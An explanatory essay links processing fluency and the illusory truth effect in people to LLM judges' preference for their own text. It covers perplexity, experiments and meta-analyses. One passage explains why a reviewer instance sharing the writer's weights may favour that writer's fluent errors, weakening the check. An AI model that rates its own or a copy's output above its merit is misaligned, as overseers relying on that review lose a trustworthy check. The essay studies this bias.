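# Processing fluency, the illusory truth effect and language models' preference for their own text

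## The comparison and the terms it uses

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in or thinks about something, together with the feeling of that ease. It affects judgements that seem unrelated to it, such as whether a statement is true. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show a tendency that looks related. When used to grade texts, a model often gives its own text higher marks than other text of similar quality. Models also usually predict their own text well, which suggests that ease may explain their ratings too. It is unclear whether people and models share a mechanism or only produce similar ratings, and several of the terms used in the comparison are easy to confuse.

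Suppose a student in a psychology experiment reads that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925. She has no idea whether this is so and gives it a middling score for truth. Two weeks later the same sentence turns up in a new list and she scores it a little higher, although nobody has given her any evidence in the meantime. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino used statements of this kind in 1977, in the first experiment to demonstrate the pattern. Repeated statements received higher truth ratings than new ones whether or not they were true, as *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts. (This is an average over many students and many statements. Any one student may well score the sentence lower the second time.)

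The language model case comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A user typed "Please list the blue items" and two OpenAI models answered. GPT-4 wrote that, as a language model, it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten common blue things and invited the user to give more context. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "Sure" and listed ten blue things. Five items appeared in both lists. The human evaluation favoured GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, but GPT-4, judging the same pair, favoured its own.

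GPT-3.5-Turbo also favoured its own answer when it judged the pair, but only GPT-4's choice went against the human verdict. The example does not show what caused these preferences. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain the figures needed to measure how predictable each list was for GPT-4. They suggest that its choice may have another cause, because a model that closely follows a policy about how to answer, such as stating its limits first, may reward answers that follow the same policy.

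### Terms from psychology

*Illusory implications*, a paper on how incidental exposure to ideas affects belief, defines fluency as the experienced ease of processing or thinking about information. Repetition is one way to raise it. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) mentions two others, printing a sentence in a legible font and having someone speak it clearly. Fluency therefore depends on both the reader and the text, and the same sentence can be easier for one person than for another, or easier for the same person on some days than on others.

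The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, whatever its actual truth. In the usual experiment, which *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes, participants first read a set of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a second set that mixes statements from the first with new ones. The size of the effect is the difference between the two groups:

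effect = (mean truth rating of repeated statements) − (mean truth rating of new statements)

The illusory truth effect is defined as a measurable difference in ratings, without reference to fluency. Fluency is the most common explanation of that difference, but it might be wrong or incomplete. Separating the effect from its explanation matters for language models because a model could show the same difference for some other reason.

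The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking or other ratings, not only truth ratings, after repeated exposure. Someone who has heard a tune five times may like it more without believing anything new. An experiment that collects only truth ratings can't distinguish this effect from the illusory truth effect, because mere exposure would raise truth ratings along with the others. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, therefore also collect ratings of importance, sentiment and interest. The result counts as illusory truth if repetition raises only the truth ratings, but is better described as mere exposure if all four rise about equally.

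### Terms from work on language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic below uses "word" for simplicity. An LLM judge is a language model used to score texts or choose between them. Developers use LLM judges to test dialogue systems, where a question can have many good answers and no single reference answer to check against. Some also use the verdicts to train other models.

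Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output above others' output by more than the difference in quality warrants. A strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's answers may be right, so measuring self-preference requires a standard of quality from outside the judge. This is usually a human rating, as in the blue-items case. Human raters have their own tastes, though. Wataoka and colleagues considered both lists of blue items to be of high quality, and GPT-4's judgment differed from the human evaluation mostly on style.

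Self-recognition is a model's accuracy in telling its own output from text by others when asked whether it wrote a given text. Self-recognition and self-preference can occur separately. A judge might favour its own text without being able to identify it, because that text has some property the judge rewards in anyone's writing. It might also identify its own text every time and still mark it fairly. The familiarity hypothesis is the claim that models prefer their own text because it has low perplexity for them, and not because it is theirs.

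### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Take a text of n words, and let p₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second word after seeing the first, and so on to pₙ. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define the perplexity of the text as

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

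which is one divided by the geometric mean of the word probabilities. The nth root is there because a product of probabilities shrinks with every word, so without it long texts would look harder than short ones merely for being long.

Suppose a model gives each word in a four-word text a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.0625, its inverse is 16, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, which is the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words each time. Now suppose one of the words has a probability of only 0.0625. The product falls to 0.0078125, its inverse rises to 128, and the perplexity rises by about two thirds, to 3.36. Taking the inverse of the ordinary average of the four probabilities would have given 2.56, so the geometric mean gives more weight to rare surprises. A text can therefore be mostly predictable and still have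 a fairly high perplexity because of a few odd words.

Perplexity depends on the model as well as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language whose only words are red, green and blue. Model A gives each word a probability of one third. Model B, trained on text in which red is common, gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 for model A and about 1.89 for model B.

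The toy language also helps explain why a model's own output is usually easy for that model. A model writes by sampling. It assigns probabilities to the possible next words, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so it often picks words with high probability. If the model later processes the text in the same context, it assigns the same probabilities as before, and most of the words again have high probability. Another author, human or machine, picks words with different probabilities, so some of that author's words will have low probability under this model. Wataoka and colleagues found that every judge whose perplexity they could compute had lower perplexity, on average, on its own output than on text from others.

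This is usually true, but not always. To see why, we can add a third model, C, that writes only "red", and compare a typical text from each of the three models.

| Text | Typical author | Perplexity for A | Perplexity for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red green blue | A | 3 | 5 |
| red red red red blue | B | 3 | 1.89 |
| red red red red red | C | 3 | 1.25 |

Model B predicts its own text much better than A's, as the familiarity hypothesis requires. But it predicts C's text better still, because C writes only the word to which B assigns the highest probability. Model A assigns every word the same probability, so its own text is no easier for it to predict than anyone else's. Real language models assign much higher probabilities to some words than to others, so they resemble B more than A. As with B and C, bland, conventional prose by another author can be more predictable for a model than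 the model's own writing. Because authorship and low perplexity don't always go together, researchers can test which of them a judge is responding to.

The definition also means that two models' perplexities are comparable only when the models use identical vocabularies, as Jurafsky and Martin warn. This problem does not arise for self-preference, where the useful comparison is between one judge's perplexities on two texts.

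### Two parallel chains

With these terms the comparison between people and models takes a simple form:

- In people: exposure → ease → a higher truth rating.
- In models: training → low perplexity → a higher rating.

The likeness is real, but each step on the model's side differs from its human counterpart. In the human experiments, exposure means that a person has encountered the particular statement before. Training gives a model general expectations about text, so a passage can have low perplexity even if it did not appear word for word in the training data. GPT-4's list of blue items, for example, need not have been in its training data. A closer human analogy may be a reader who finds a new essay easy to read because its style has been familiar to her all her life.

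Ease and perplexity also differ. Ease is a feeling, and a person who notices that it has an irrelevant cause, such as a clean printout, can set it aside, which psychologists call discounting. Perplexity is a number that a researcher calculates from a model's word probabilities. A model must compute those probabilities to write, but that doesn't mean they influence its verdict when it is asked to judge text.

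The ratings also differ. People in the illusory truth experiments rate truth, while most LLM judges rate quality or helpfulness. A judge that gives higher marks to predictable prose might therefore be closer to showing the mere exposure effect than the illusory truth effect. Its marks for style are weak evidence of whether a model would accept a false claim because the wording was familiar.

### What "the same mechanism" would require

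Similar ratings don't establish a shared mechanism. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, point out that a model might show an illusory truth effect because people often take repeated claims to be true and the model reproduces this pattern from its training text. That could happen whether or not anything inside the model works like fluency.

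A stricter test treats a rating (R) as depending on the text's quality (Q), how easy it is for the reader to process (E), and its authorship (A), meaning whether the reader wrote it. Three conditions must hold for the familiarity hypothesis to be true and for the mechanism to match the human one.

**E must vary while Q stays the same.** Good writing is often easy to read, and true statements may be easier to predict than false ones. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) presents a fact-checking method based on the second idea. In its example, a model that has absorbed accurate text assigns a probability of 0.7 to "information" after "5G communication transmits", and 0.0002 to "COVID-19". Psychologists call how well a signal tracks truth in a given environment its cue validity. Where low perplexity has high cue validity, a judge that rewards it is using decent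 evidence, and it would be a mistake to call the result a bias. Psychologists avoid this problem by repeating statements, which makes them easier to read without changing whether they are true. Studies of models need an equivalent, such as two versions of an answer that match in content and quality and differ only in how predictable the wording is to the judge.

**R must respond to E.** If a researcher lowers a text's perplexity without changing its quality, the rating should go up. A correlation between perplexity and rating is weaker evidence, because predictable texts may also differ from unpredictable ones in length, tone or subject, and the judge may be reacting to any of these.

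**A must have no further effect once E and Q are fixed.** If a judge compares its own text with one by another author, and the two are equally good and equally predictable, it should have no preference. If it still favours its own, something besides familiarity is affecting its choice, and self-recognition is an obvious candidate. The human experiments rarely face this problem, since participants rate statements that the experimenter supplied. Ease could also explain part of a judge's preference and authorship the rest. Models would then share something with people, but the familiarity hypothesis would be false as a full account of self-preference.

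The blue-items example cannot settle any of this, because the two answers differed in content and manner as well as in authorship, and their perplexity for GPT-4 is unknown.

### Why the answer matters

An instance is one running copy of a model. Instances of the same model share its weights, the learned numbers that determine the probabilities it assigns to words. Developers can have one instance draft a report, another check it and a third decide what to do with it. The second and third then read text written by a copy of themselves. Given the same context, the copies assign words the same probabilities, so text that was easy for the writer tends to be easy for the reader, although a different context can weaken this tendency.

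If ease raises ratings, an argument from one instance has an advantage unrelated to its quality when another instance of the same model reads it. A reviewer with the same weights would then be a poor check on the mistakes that the model tends to make fluently. The remedy depends on the cause. Under the familiarity hypothesis, removing the author's name would do nothing, while rewording the argument to make it less predictable to the reader should reduce the advantage. If authorship itself matters, rewording would help only so far as it stopped the reader from recognising the text, and a label naming the model that wrote it could bring the preference back.

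## Experiments on people: repetition, ease and judged truth

Psychologists have studied how repetition affects judged truth for almost fifty years, mostly with variants of one simple design. In the 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, participants judged the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", though it is a rodent). According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, half of the statements in the second and third sessions were repeats, and their truth ratings rose each time.

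In most later experiments, participants first see the statements during a task that doesn't involve judging truth, such as sorting them by topic or rating how interesting they are. They rate the statements' truth only after a delay of minutes or weeks.

Researchers often pretest their statements on other people. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had 77 people rate 240 candidate statements, then kept the 64 true and 64 false ones whose average ratings were closest to the middle of the scale. They rotated these statements across participants, so that a statement repeated for one person was new to another. Across the whole group, the repeated and new sets therefore contained the same statements, which rules out the possibility that the repeated ones just happened to be more believable.

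### The average effect and its spread

Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of these experiments in 2010, covering 51 studies from 2006 or earlier. To combine results from different rating scales, they used standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary. People rated repeated statements 0.53 standard deviations truer than new statements in the same session. The difference was 0.39 when researchers compared people's later rating of a statement with their first rating.

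*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye et al., 2026) covers 182 studies, with 366 measurements of the effect and 31,184 participants. The estimated effect size is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

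That estimate already corrects for publication bias, which there was good reason to suspect. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result. When Ye and colleagues plotted each result against its precision, they found few small studies with weak or negative results, although chance alone should have produced some. They therefore used a regression that relates effect size to a study's imprecision, and took its prediction for a perfectly precise study as their estimate. This correction is an informed guess, because nobody can see the unpublished results. The team also had to fill in missing figures, including a correlation for 282 of the 366 measurements. Under other assumptions about these figures, the estimate ranges from 0.35 to 0.44.

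The study by Henderson and colleagues is more reassuring on this point than any correction. It was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data, and would have published a null result too. The researchers found the effect at all four delays they tested.

The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect varies between measurements with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Differences in design explain about 37% of the variation between studies. The table gives the average effect for some of these designs, without adjusting for other differences between the studies.

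| Design | Effect | 95% interval | Measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants judged truth at first exposure | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Participants did an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| Participants only read or listened at first exposure | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| A cue marked the statement as false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
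| A cue marked the statement as true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Same meaning in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

The figure for headlines may be low because researchers usually want realistic ones and don't select them for being hard to judge. People may also read anything that looks like a social media post with more suspicion.

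Repetition raised the judged truth of false statements about as much as that of true ones (0.33 and 0.46, a difference well within chance). A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether it came before the first reading or before the truth ratings. The last row of the table suggests that the effect doesn't require the same wording, since the interval lies well above zero. Sixteen measurements are too few to show that rewording makes the effect stronger.

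### More repetitions

Hasher's participants encountered each repeated statement at most three times, but people may encounter an advertisement or a political slogan dozens of times. Hassan and Barber therefore showed trivia statements, all of them true, up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Participants rated how interesting each statement was each time it appeared. A week later, they rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6. The final samples were small, with 51 and 57 people.

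| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, experiment 1 | Mean truth rating, experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single exposure produced about half of the total rise in both experiments. In the second, ratings rose by 0.62 after one exposure and by another 0.61 over the next 26. Differences among 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not statistically significant.

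Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic because each person's ratings correlated better with the logarithm of the number of exposures (plus one) than with the number itself. In the second experiment, the correlations averaged 0.56 for the logarithm and 0.47 for the number. But a logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, and these ratings level off faster. Going from 0 exposures to 1 doubles the count-plus-one and raised ratings by 0.62. Going from 1 to 27 is nearly four more doublings, which raised ratings by about 0.16 each. Hassan and Barber compared the logarithm only with a straight line, so their data support a curve that is steep at first and then nearly flat, but no particular formula.

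Truth ratings might eventually fall with more repetition. A meta-analysis of the mere exposure effect by Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises up to about 62 exposures and then declines. Participants in these two experiments didn't see any statement often enough to test whether judged truth follows the same pattern.

### Longer delays

Dechêne and colleagues found no relation between the size of the effect and the time between exposure and test. This was odd, because the usual explanations all depend on memory in some way and memory fades. But nearly all of their comparisons were between different studies, which used different people, tasks and statements.

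Henderson and colleagues instead followed the same people for a month. Participants sorted 64 statements by topic, then immediately rated 16 of them for truth alongside 16 new ones. They did the same with different statements after a day, a week and a month. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements stayed between 4.12 and 4.14, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell. The researchers analysed data from 567 people, 507 of whom were still taking part at the end.

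This is the best evidence on delay, but it isn't conclusive. Two earlier experiments compared delays of minutes and a week, with opposite results. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes and a clear one after a week, while Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber found a large effect after a few minutes and a smaller one after a week. The 2026 meta-analysis shows no steady decline with delay. Small design choices, especially the task at first exposure, probably change how delay affects the result. Design also matters for the size of the effect. One exposure, tested a week later, added 0.5 to 0.6 points on Hassan and Barber's six-point scale but only 0.27 points on Henderson's seven-point scale.

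Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The face of illusory truth*, tracked signs of ease as well as judged truth over time. They tested 75 students ten minutes and one week after exposure, timing every judgement and recording facial muscle activity. Students called repeated statements true more often, judged them faster and frowned less. These differences were all smaller after a week. The researchers estimated from their model that the speed advantage fell to about a third of its earlier size and that the difference in frowning almost vanished. Faster responses and relaxed brows are only indirect signs of ease, and the brow muscle also responds to mood, but both effects faded along with the effect on judged truth.

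### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement does more than make it easier to process. Someone who sees it again may remember it, or may assume that it came from a reliable source that they have since forgotten. To test whether ease alone affects how true a statement seems, researchers have to make statements easier to process without repeating them.

In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied how easy statements were to read by changing the colour of the print. Participants were more inclined to believe statements that contrasted strongly with the background than those that were harder to read. Hassan and Barber cite this result, and a similar one for speech that is easy to understand, as evidence that illusions of truth can occur without repetition.

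In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether rhyme makes a saying seem more accurate. One group might judge "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" while another judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", which means the same thing. No one saw both versions. On average, people rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. This advantage shrank considerably when the researchers told participants to separate a saying's poetic form from its content. That looks like discounting, since the instruction pointed to an irrelevant reason why the saying might appeal.

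The findings on colour contrast and rhyme have a weaker record than the repetition effect, which Stump and colleagues count as reproduced in more than 80 published articles. The 2026 meta-analysis pools repetition experiments, so its estimate is not direct evidence for an effect of colour contrast or rhyme. Koch and Forgas varied how readable statements were and reproduced the truth effect among people in a neutral mood, but not among people put in a negative mood by a film clip. Filkuková and Klempe found no significant difference in credibility between rhyming and non-rhyming advertising slogans when their questions focused on the slogans' content. Besides making text easier to read, rhyme is pleasant and may remind people of proverbs, which they associate with accumulated wisdom.

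Ease may also make a statement seem truer only when the statement is easier than those around it. In a 2009 experiment, Dechêne and colleagues found that the truth effect appeared only when participants saw a mix of easy and difficult statements. If that is right, familiarity would not make statements seem truer in a list where all of them are familiar. The 2026 meta-analysis can't confirm this. Only five of its measurements come from designs in which some people judged only repeated statements and others only new ones, and their average of 0.17 has an interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

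### What weakens the effect

Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition raises truth ratings even for statements that contradict what participants know, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, note that this held even when participants gave the correct answer afterwards. The evidence conflicts for extremely implausible statements. Hassan and Barber list "The earth is a perfect square" among the statements that repetition can make more credible, but Ye and colleagues conclude that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more credible.

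In 1992, Begg and colleagues tested whether people ignore repetition by a source they know to be unreliable, as one would expect a careful reader to do. Hassan and Barber cite this work for the view that the illusory truth effect does not depend on the source, while Riesthuis and Woods cite its fourth experiment as a case where an untrustworthy voice removed the effect.

The pooled evidence suggests that a clear cue about the source can reverse the illusory truth effect. Participants might learn, for example, that everything a female voice said was untrue. Across 16 measurements with such cues, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of −0.73, meaning that people trusted the discredited statements less than ones they had never seen. Delayed feedback that a statement was false had an even larger effect, −1.12, though this came from only seven measurements. Labels attached to false statements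 made no reliable difference. Memory may explain some of the disagreement, because a warning about a source can help only if the reader still remembers it when the statement appears again.

A simpler protection is to ask people whether a statement is true when they first encounter it, which almost removes the effect. This makes Hasher's original result a little surprising, since those participants judged truth in every session. Ye and colleagues note that an early truth judgement seems to protect people mainly when the test follows soon afterwards, and that the protection fades after about two days. Hasher's participants waited two weeks, which may explain the result. An early judgement may also work because people remember the rating they gave and try to be consistent.

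Distraction can also reduce the effect. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, had predicted that a second task would strengthen it by taking people's minds off the question of truth. Their main distracting task was to say whether an underlined word in each statement had fewer than three vowels. The first of their three experiments found no significant difference between people with and without a second task, but in the other two the task made the effect smaller.

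| When participants did the vowel task | Gain from repetition, experiment 2 | Gain from repetition, experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| At first exposure | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| While rating truth | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Both times | 0.04 | 0.36 |

These gains are in points on a six-point scale. Reading time can't be the whole explanation, because people who did the second task only during the truth ratings had first seen the statements under the same conditions as people who never did it. People probably have to understand a statement as a meaningful claim before repeating it can make it seem much truer. Consistent with this, Ly and colleagues found that people who did the second task more accurately also showed a larger repetition effect. The correlation was modest, at 0.25 across four experiments, and may partly reflect how attentive people were in general.

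### Opinions and contested claims

Trivia is convenient for experiments because few people care about it, but persuasion usually concerns things they do care about. For evidence on opinions, researchers long relied on a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues. They reported that repetition raised ratings of social and political opinions as well as factual statements, but the result was not statistically significant, and they did not test opinions separately. According to Riesthuis and Woods, about 55 articles had nevertheless cited the study as evidence that the effect extends to opinions.

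Their own three experiments, with 552 participants, gave mixed results. In the first two, participants began by classifying each statement as a fact or an opinion. Repetition raised truth ratings of factual statements, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale for true ones and 0.49 for false ones in the first experiment. It had no detectable effect on ratings of opinions, whether general ("Walter Hunt was a brilliant inventor who created the safety pin") or political ("The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime"). In the third experiment, participants sorted the statements by topic instead, and repetition raised ratings by about 0.12 points for true statements and both kinds of opinion.

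So repetition can apparently make an opinion seem truer, provided nothing prompts people to notice that it is an opinion. The effect was small, however, and Riesthuis and Woods had decided beforehand that a shift of less than 0.2 points would be too small to matter in practice. They could not tell from their data whether the true shift was above or below that threshold.

They also found that repetition lowered ratings by about 0.2 points for general opinions that participants had correctly classified as opinions. This result is less convincing because the researchers dropped the repeated opinions that a participant had mistaken for facts but could not do the same for the new ones, which nobody had classified. The repeated set therefore contained only statements that participants had classified as opinions, and people may give such statements lower truth ratings even without repetition.

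Claims that people already reject are a harder test of whether repetition increases belief. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, 2024) showed participants claims that fit climate science, claims typical of climate sceptics and filler claims about the weather. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated these and some new claims on a six-point scale. The main analyses covered only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

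These people gave the scientific claims higher ratings, but repetition also raised their ratings of the sceptical claims, from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second. Ratings of the scientific claims rose somewhat more (by 0.75 and 0.86 points), though the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, sceptical claims that people had seen once before scored slightly higher than scientific claims they had never seen (3.78 against 3.70). Among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, repetition raised ratings of the sceptical claims from 2.97 to 3.50.

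The study has weaknesses. In the second experiment, each person saw only two sceptical claims twice, and the researchers excluded 77 of 197 respondents for looking up answers or failing a check against automated responses. They tested no delay longer than fifteen minutes. The setting was also unusually calm, since the participants thought they were reading trivia and nobody was trying to change their minds.

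Repetition can backfire by making readers trust the speaker less. Koch and Zerback had people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Their analysis suggested that repetition made the claim more believable, but also that readers began to see it as an attempt to persuade them and trusted the speaker less, which lowered their belief in the claim.

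### How far ratings move

Most of these shifts are less than one scale point. When one earlier exposure had an effect in the experiments with seven-point scales, it moved average ratings by 0.12 to 0.68 points, or about 2% to 11% of the scale's range. Shifts were often larger on six-point scales, but it took 27 exposures in Hassan and Barber's second experiment to move the average by 1.23 points. A single exposure produced a shift that large only in the third experiment by Ly and colleagues.

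Not everyone shows the illusory truth effect. In the study by Henderson and colleagues, 85% of participants rated repeated statements as truer, on average, than new ones over the whole month, and 61% did so at the one-month test alone.

The effect of a small increase in a truth rating depends on where the rating starts. Most of these experiments use statements that people rate near the middle of the scale, where Riesthuis and Woods argue that an increase of 0.2 points may be enough to move someone from doubt to mild belief. The same increase matters much less for a claim that people firmly reject. When Jiang and colleagues analysed only claims that participants had identified as sceptical, repetition raised the estimated average rating from 2.46 to 3.14, which is still on the "false" side of a six-point scale.

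## Why ease raises judged truth, and what would correspond to it in a model

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for these shifts in judged truth. People may mistake a feeling of ease for a sign of truth, or rely on ease because experience has taught them that true statements tend to be easier to process. They may also recognise a statement from an earlier encounter, or find that it fits with what is already in memory. More than one of these may affect the same judgement. A language model would have to meet different conditions for each explanation to apply to it.

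### A feeling with an unclear cause

Norbert Schwarz, Rolf Reber, Piotr Winkielman and others start from the observation that people notice how easily they are thinking but often misjudge why. A sentence may be easy to read because of its dark ink, and the reader may take that ease as a sign that the claim is familiar or correct. The 1999 experiment on print colour, described in *Processing of veracity cues*, fits this account. Participants called statements printed in yellow on white paper true about as often as chance, but called black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true.

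Ease may raise judged truth partly because it feels pleasant. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, argue that ease feels mildly positive because it usually accompanies low effort and familiar, predictable surroundings. People's smiling muscles become more active when they see something easy to process. *Is it all about the feeling?* suggests that people may also use this feeling to judge truth. The facial recordings behind that suggestion come from people reading sets of three words that did or didn't belong together, so they are only indirect evidence about truth. If the suggestion is right, repetition should raise liking and truth ratings together, and the mere exposure effect and the illusory truth effect would share a cause.

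According to Winkielman and colleagues, ease can affect people without their being conscious of it. Someone may recognise a familiar face quickly without feeling that it was easy, and the speed can still affect their reaction. In one study, faces that participants had seen repeatedly looked happier to them than new faces did.

Researchers have also modeled this broader notion of ease computationally. In early models, they gave a pattern to a neural network and measured how long the network took to settle into a stable state, or how many of its units changed. Ease depended on how closely the pattern matched what the network had learned. Later models measured the overlap between stored information and a new stimulus, and many researchers now describe ease in terms of successful prediction. This computational work is the part of the human theory closest to perplexity, but researchers built these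 models mainly to explain why people like familiar or typical things, not why they believe sentences.

Ease also depends on the task. People like an androgynous face when they only have to say whether a picture shows a face, but dislike it when they have to classify it as male or female, which is harder. Expectations matter too. In 1998, Whittlesea and Williams showed that something can feel familiar just because it is easier to process than people expected, even if it isn't especially easy.

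### Discounting

If people mistakenly attribute ease of reading to what they are judging, they should stop relying on it once they notice its real cause. Oppenheimer and Frank (2007), in *A rose in any other font would not smell as sweet*, asked students to rate how typical 60 items were of their categories, such as a robin of birds, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.26 when the list appeared in a clear font and 6.11 when it appeared in a smaller, less readable one. In a later experiment, the difficult version used the clear font but looked as if the printer was low on toner, and it received higher ratings than the easy version, 6.27 against 6.12. Oppenheimer and Frank conclude that students noticed the faulty print, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. A simpler explanation, that difficult reading puts people in a bad mood and lowers all their ratings, doesn't predict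 this reversal.

The differences are tiny, however, and the reversal is less secure than it looks. The control groups in the two experiments rated the same items in the same clear font, yet their averages, 6.26 and 6.12, differed by about as much as the font or the toner changed the ratings. The analyses also compared averages for the 60 items, so they don't account for how much students differ from one another. In a follow-up, 39 students rated birds and mammals in both fonts, a week apart, and the difficult font lowered their ratings by 0.46 points. This supports the font effect, but the follow-up had no low-toner version.

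These ratings were also of typicality, not truth. Still, earlier work by Oppenheimer fits the same pattern. Readers thought an author less intelligent when the text was in a difficult font, but more intelligent when low toner made it hard to read. People also underestimated how common famous surnames such as Clinton were, apparently because they attributed the name's familiarity to the famous person. The closest evidence on judged truth is the rhyme experiment, in which telling people to separate form from content reduced the advantage of rhyming sayings.

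### Ease as a learned cue

It may be reasonable to rely on ease when judging truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people do this because they have learned that claims that are easy to process tend to be true. For example, an event has one correct date and many wrong ones, so people may well hear the correct date more often than any particular wrong one. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as a cue that people can observe directly and use to judge something they can't, such as whether a claim is true.

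If people learned this link, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach trained participants on statements of which the easy ones were false and the difficult ones true. Afterwards, they tended to take ease as a sign of falsehood. In one experiment, this lesson carried over from colour contrast to repetition, although the training had not linked repetition to falsehood. In later work by others it did not carry over, and participants found the link harder to reverse when the training used repetition. Ease from different sources may therefore be less interchangeable than Unkelbach supposed, or participants may have learned only a rule about the colour of the print.

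Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that what people infer from this ease can change. The wording of the question can change the inference. In 2020, Corneille and colleagues asked people whether statements had previously appeared as fake news on social media. Repetition made people more likely to say yes, but it made statements seem truer when people were asked only about truth.

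It is less clear that true statements are easier to process in ordinary life. In a series of experiments with 712 people, participants found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they knew which were true. Ease may therefore be a better sign of what a person already believes than of what is true. If someone has many false beliefs, ease could seem to confirm them.

### When ease is good evidence

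The numbers in this example are invented, to show when it is reasonable to rely on ease. Suppose a reader faces 200 claims, half of them true. She finds 70 of the 100 true claims easy to process, and 40 of the 100 false ones. If a claim is easy, the probability that it is true is

P(true | easy) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64

Of the 110 easy claims, 70 are true, so a reader is using the evidence correctly when she raises her estimate that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.64 because it is easy.

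Now suppose she wrote all 200 claims herself and finds every one of them easy for that reason. Ease is present whether a claim is true or false, so

P(true | easy) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

and she should not change her estimate at all. If she keeps using the old rule, she will put the probability at 0.64 when it is only 0.5. A careful writer may have good reason to start above 0.5, but that reason is her record of being right, and the ease adds nothing to it.

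A real language model would probably be less extreme. Some of its own sentences are more predictable to it than others, and its false sentences may be slightly less predictable than its true ones. If 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones were easy, the probability that an easy claim is true would be about 0.51. Ease would then be such weak evidence of truth that a judge could almost ignore it.

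### When difficulty raises ratings

Difficulty can also improve an evaluation, depending on what people take it to mean. Winkielman and Schwarz asked participants to recall either four childhood events or twelve, which is harder. When the researchers suggested that difficulty was a sign that nothing bad had happened, people who recalled twelve events could rate their childhoods more positively than people who recalled four. The pattern reversed when they suggested that difficulty was a sign of an unhappy childhood.

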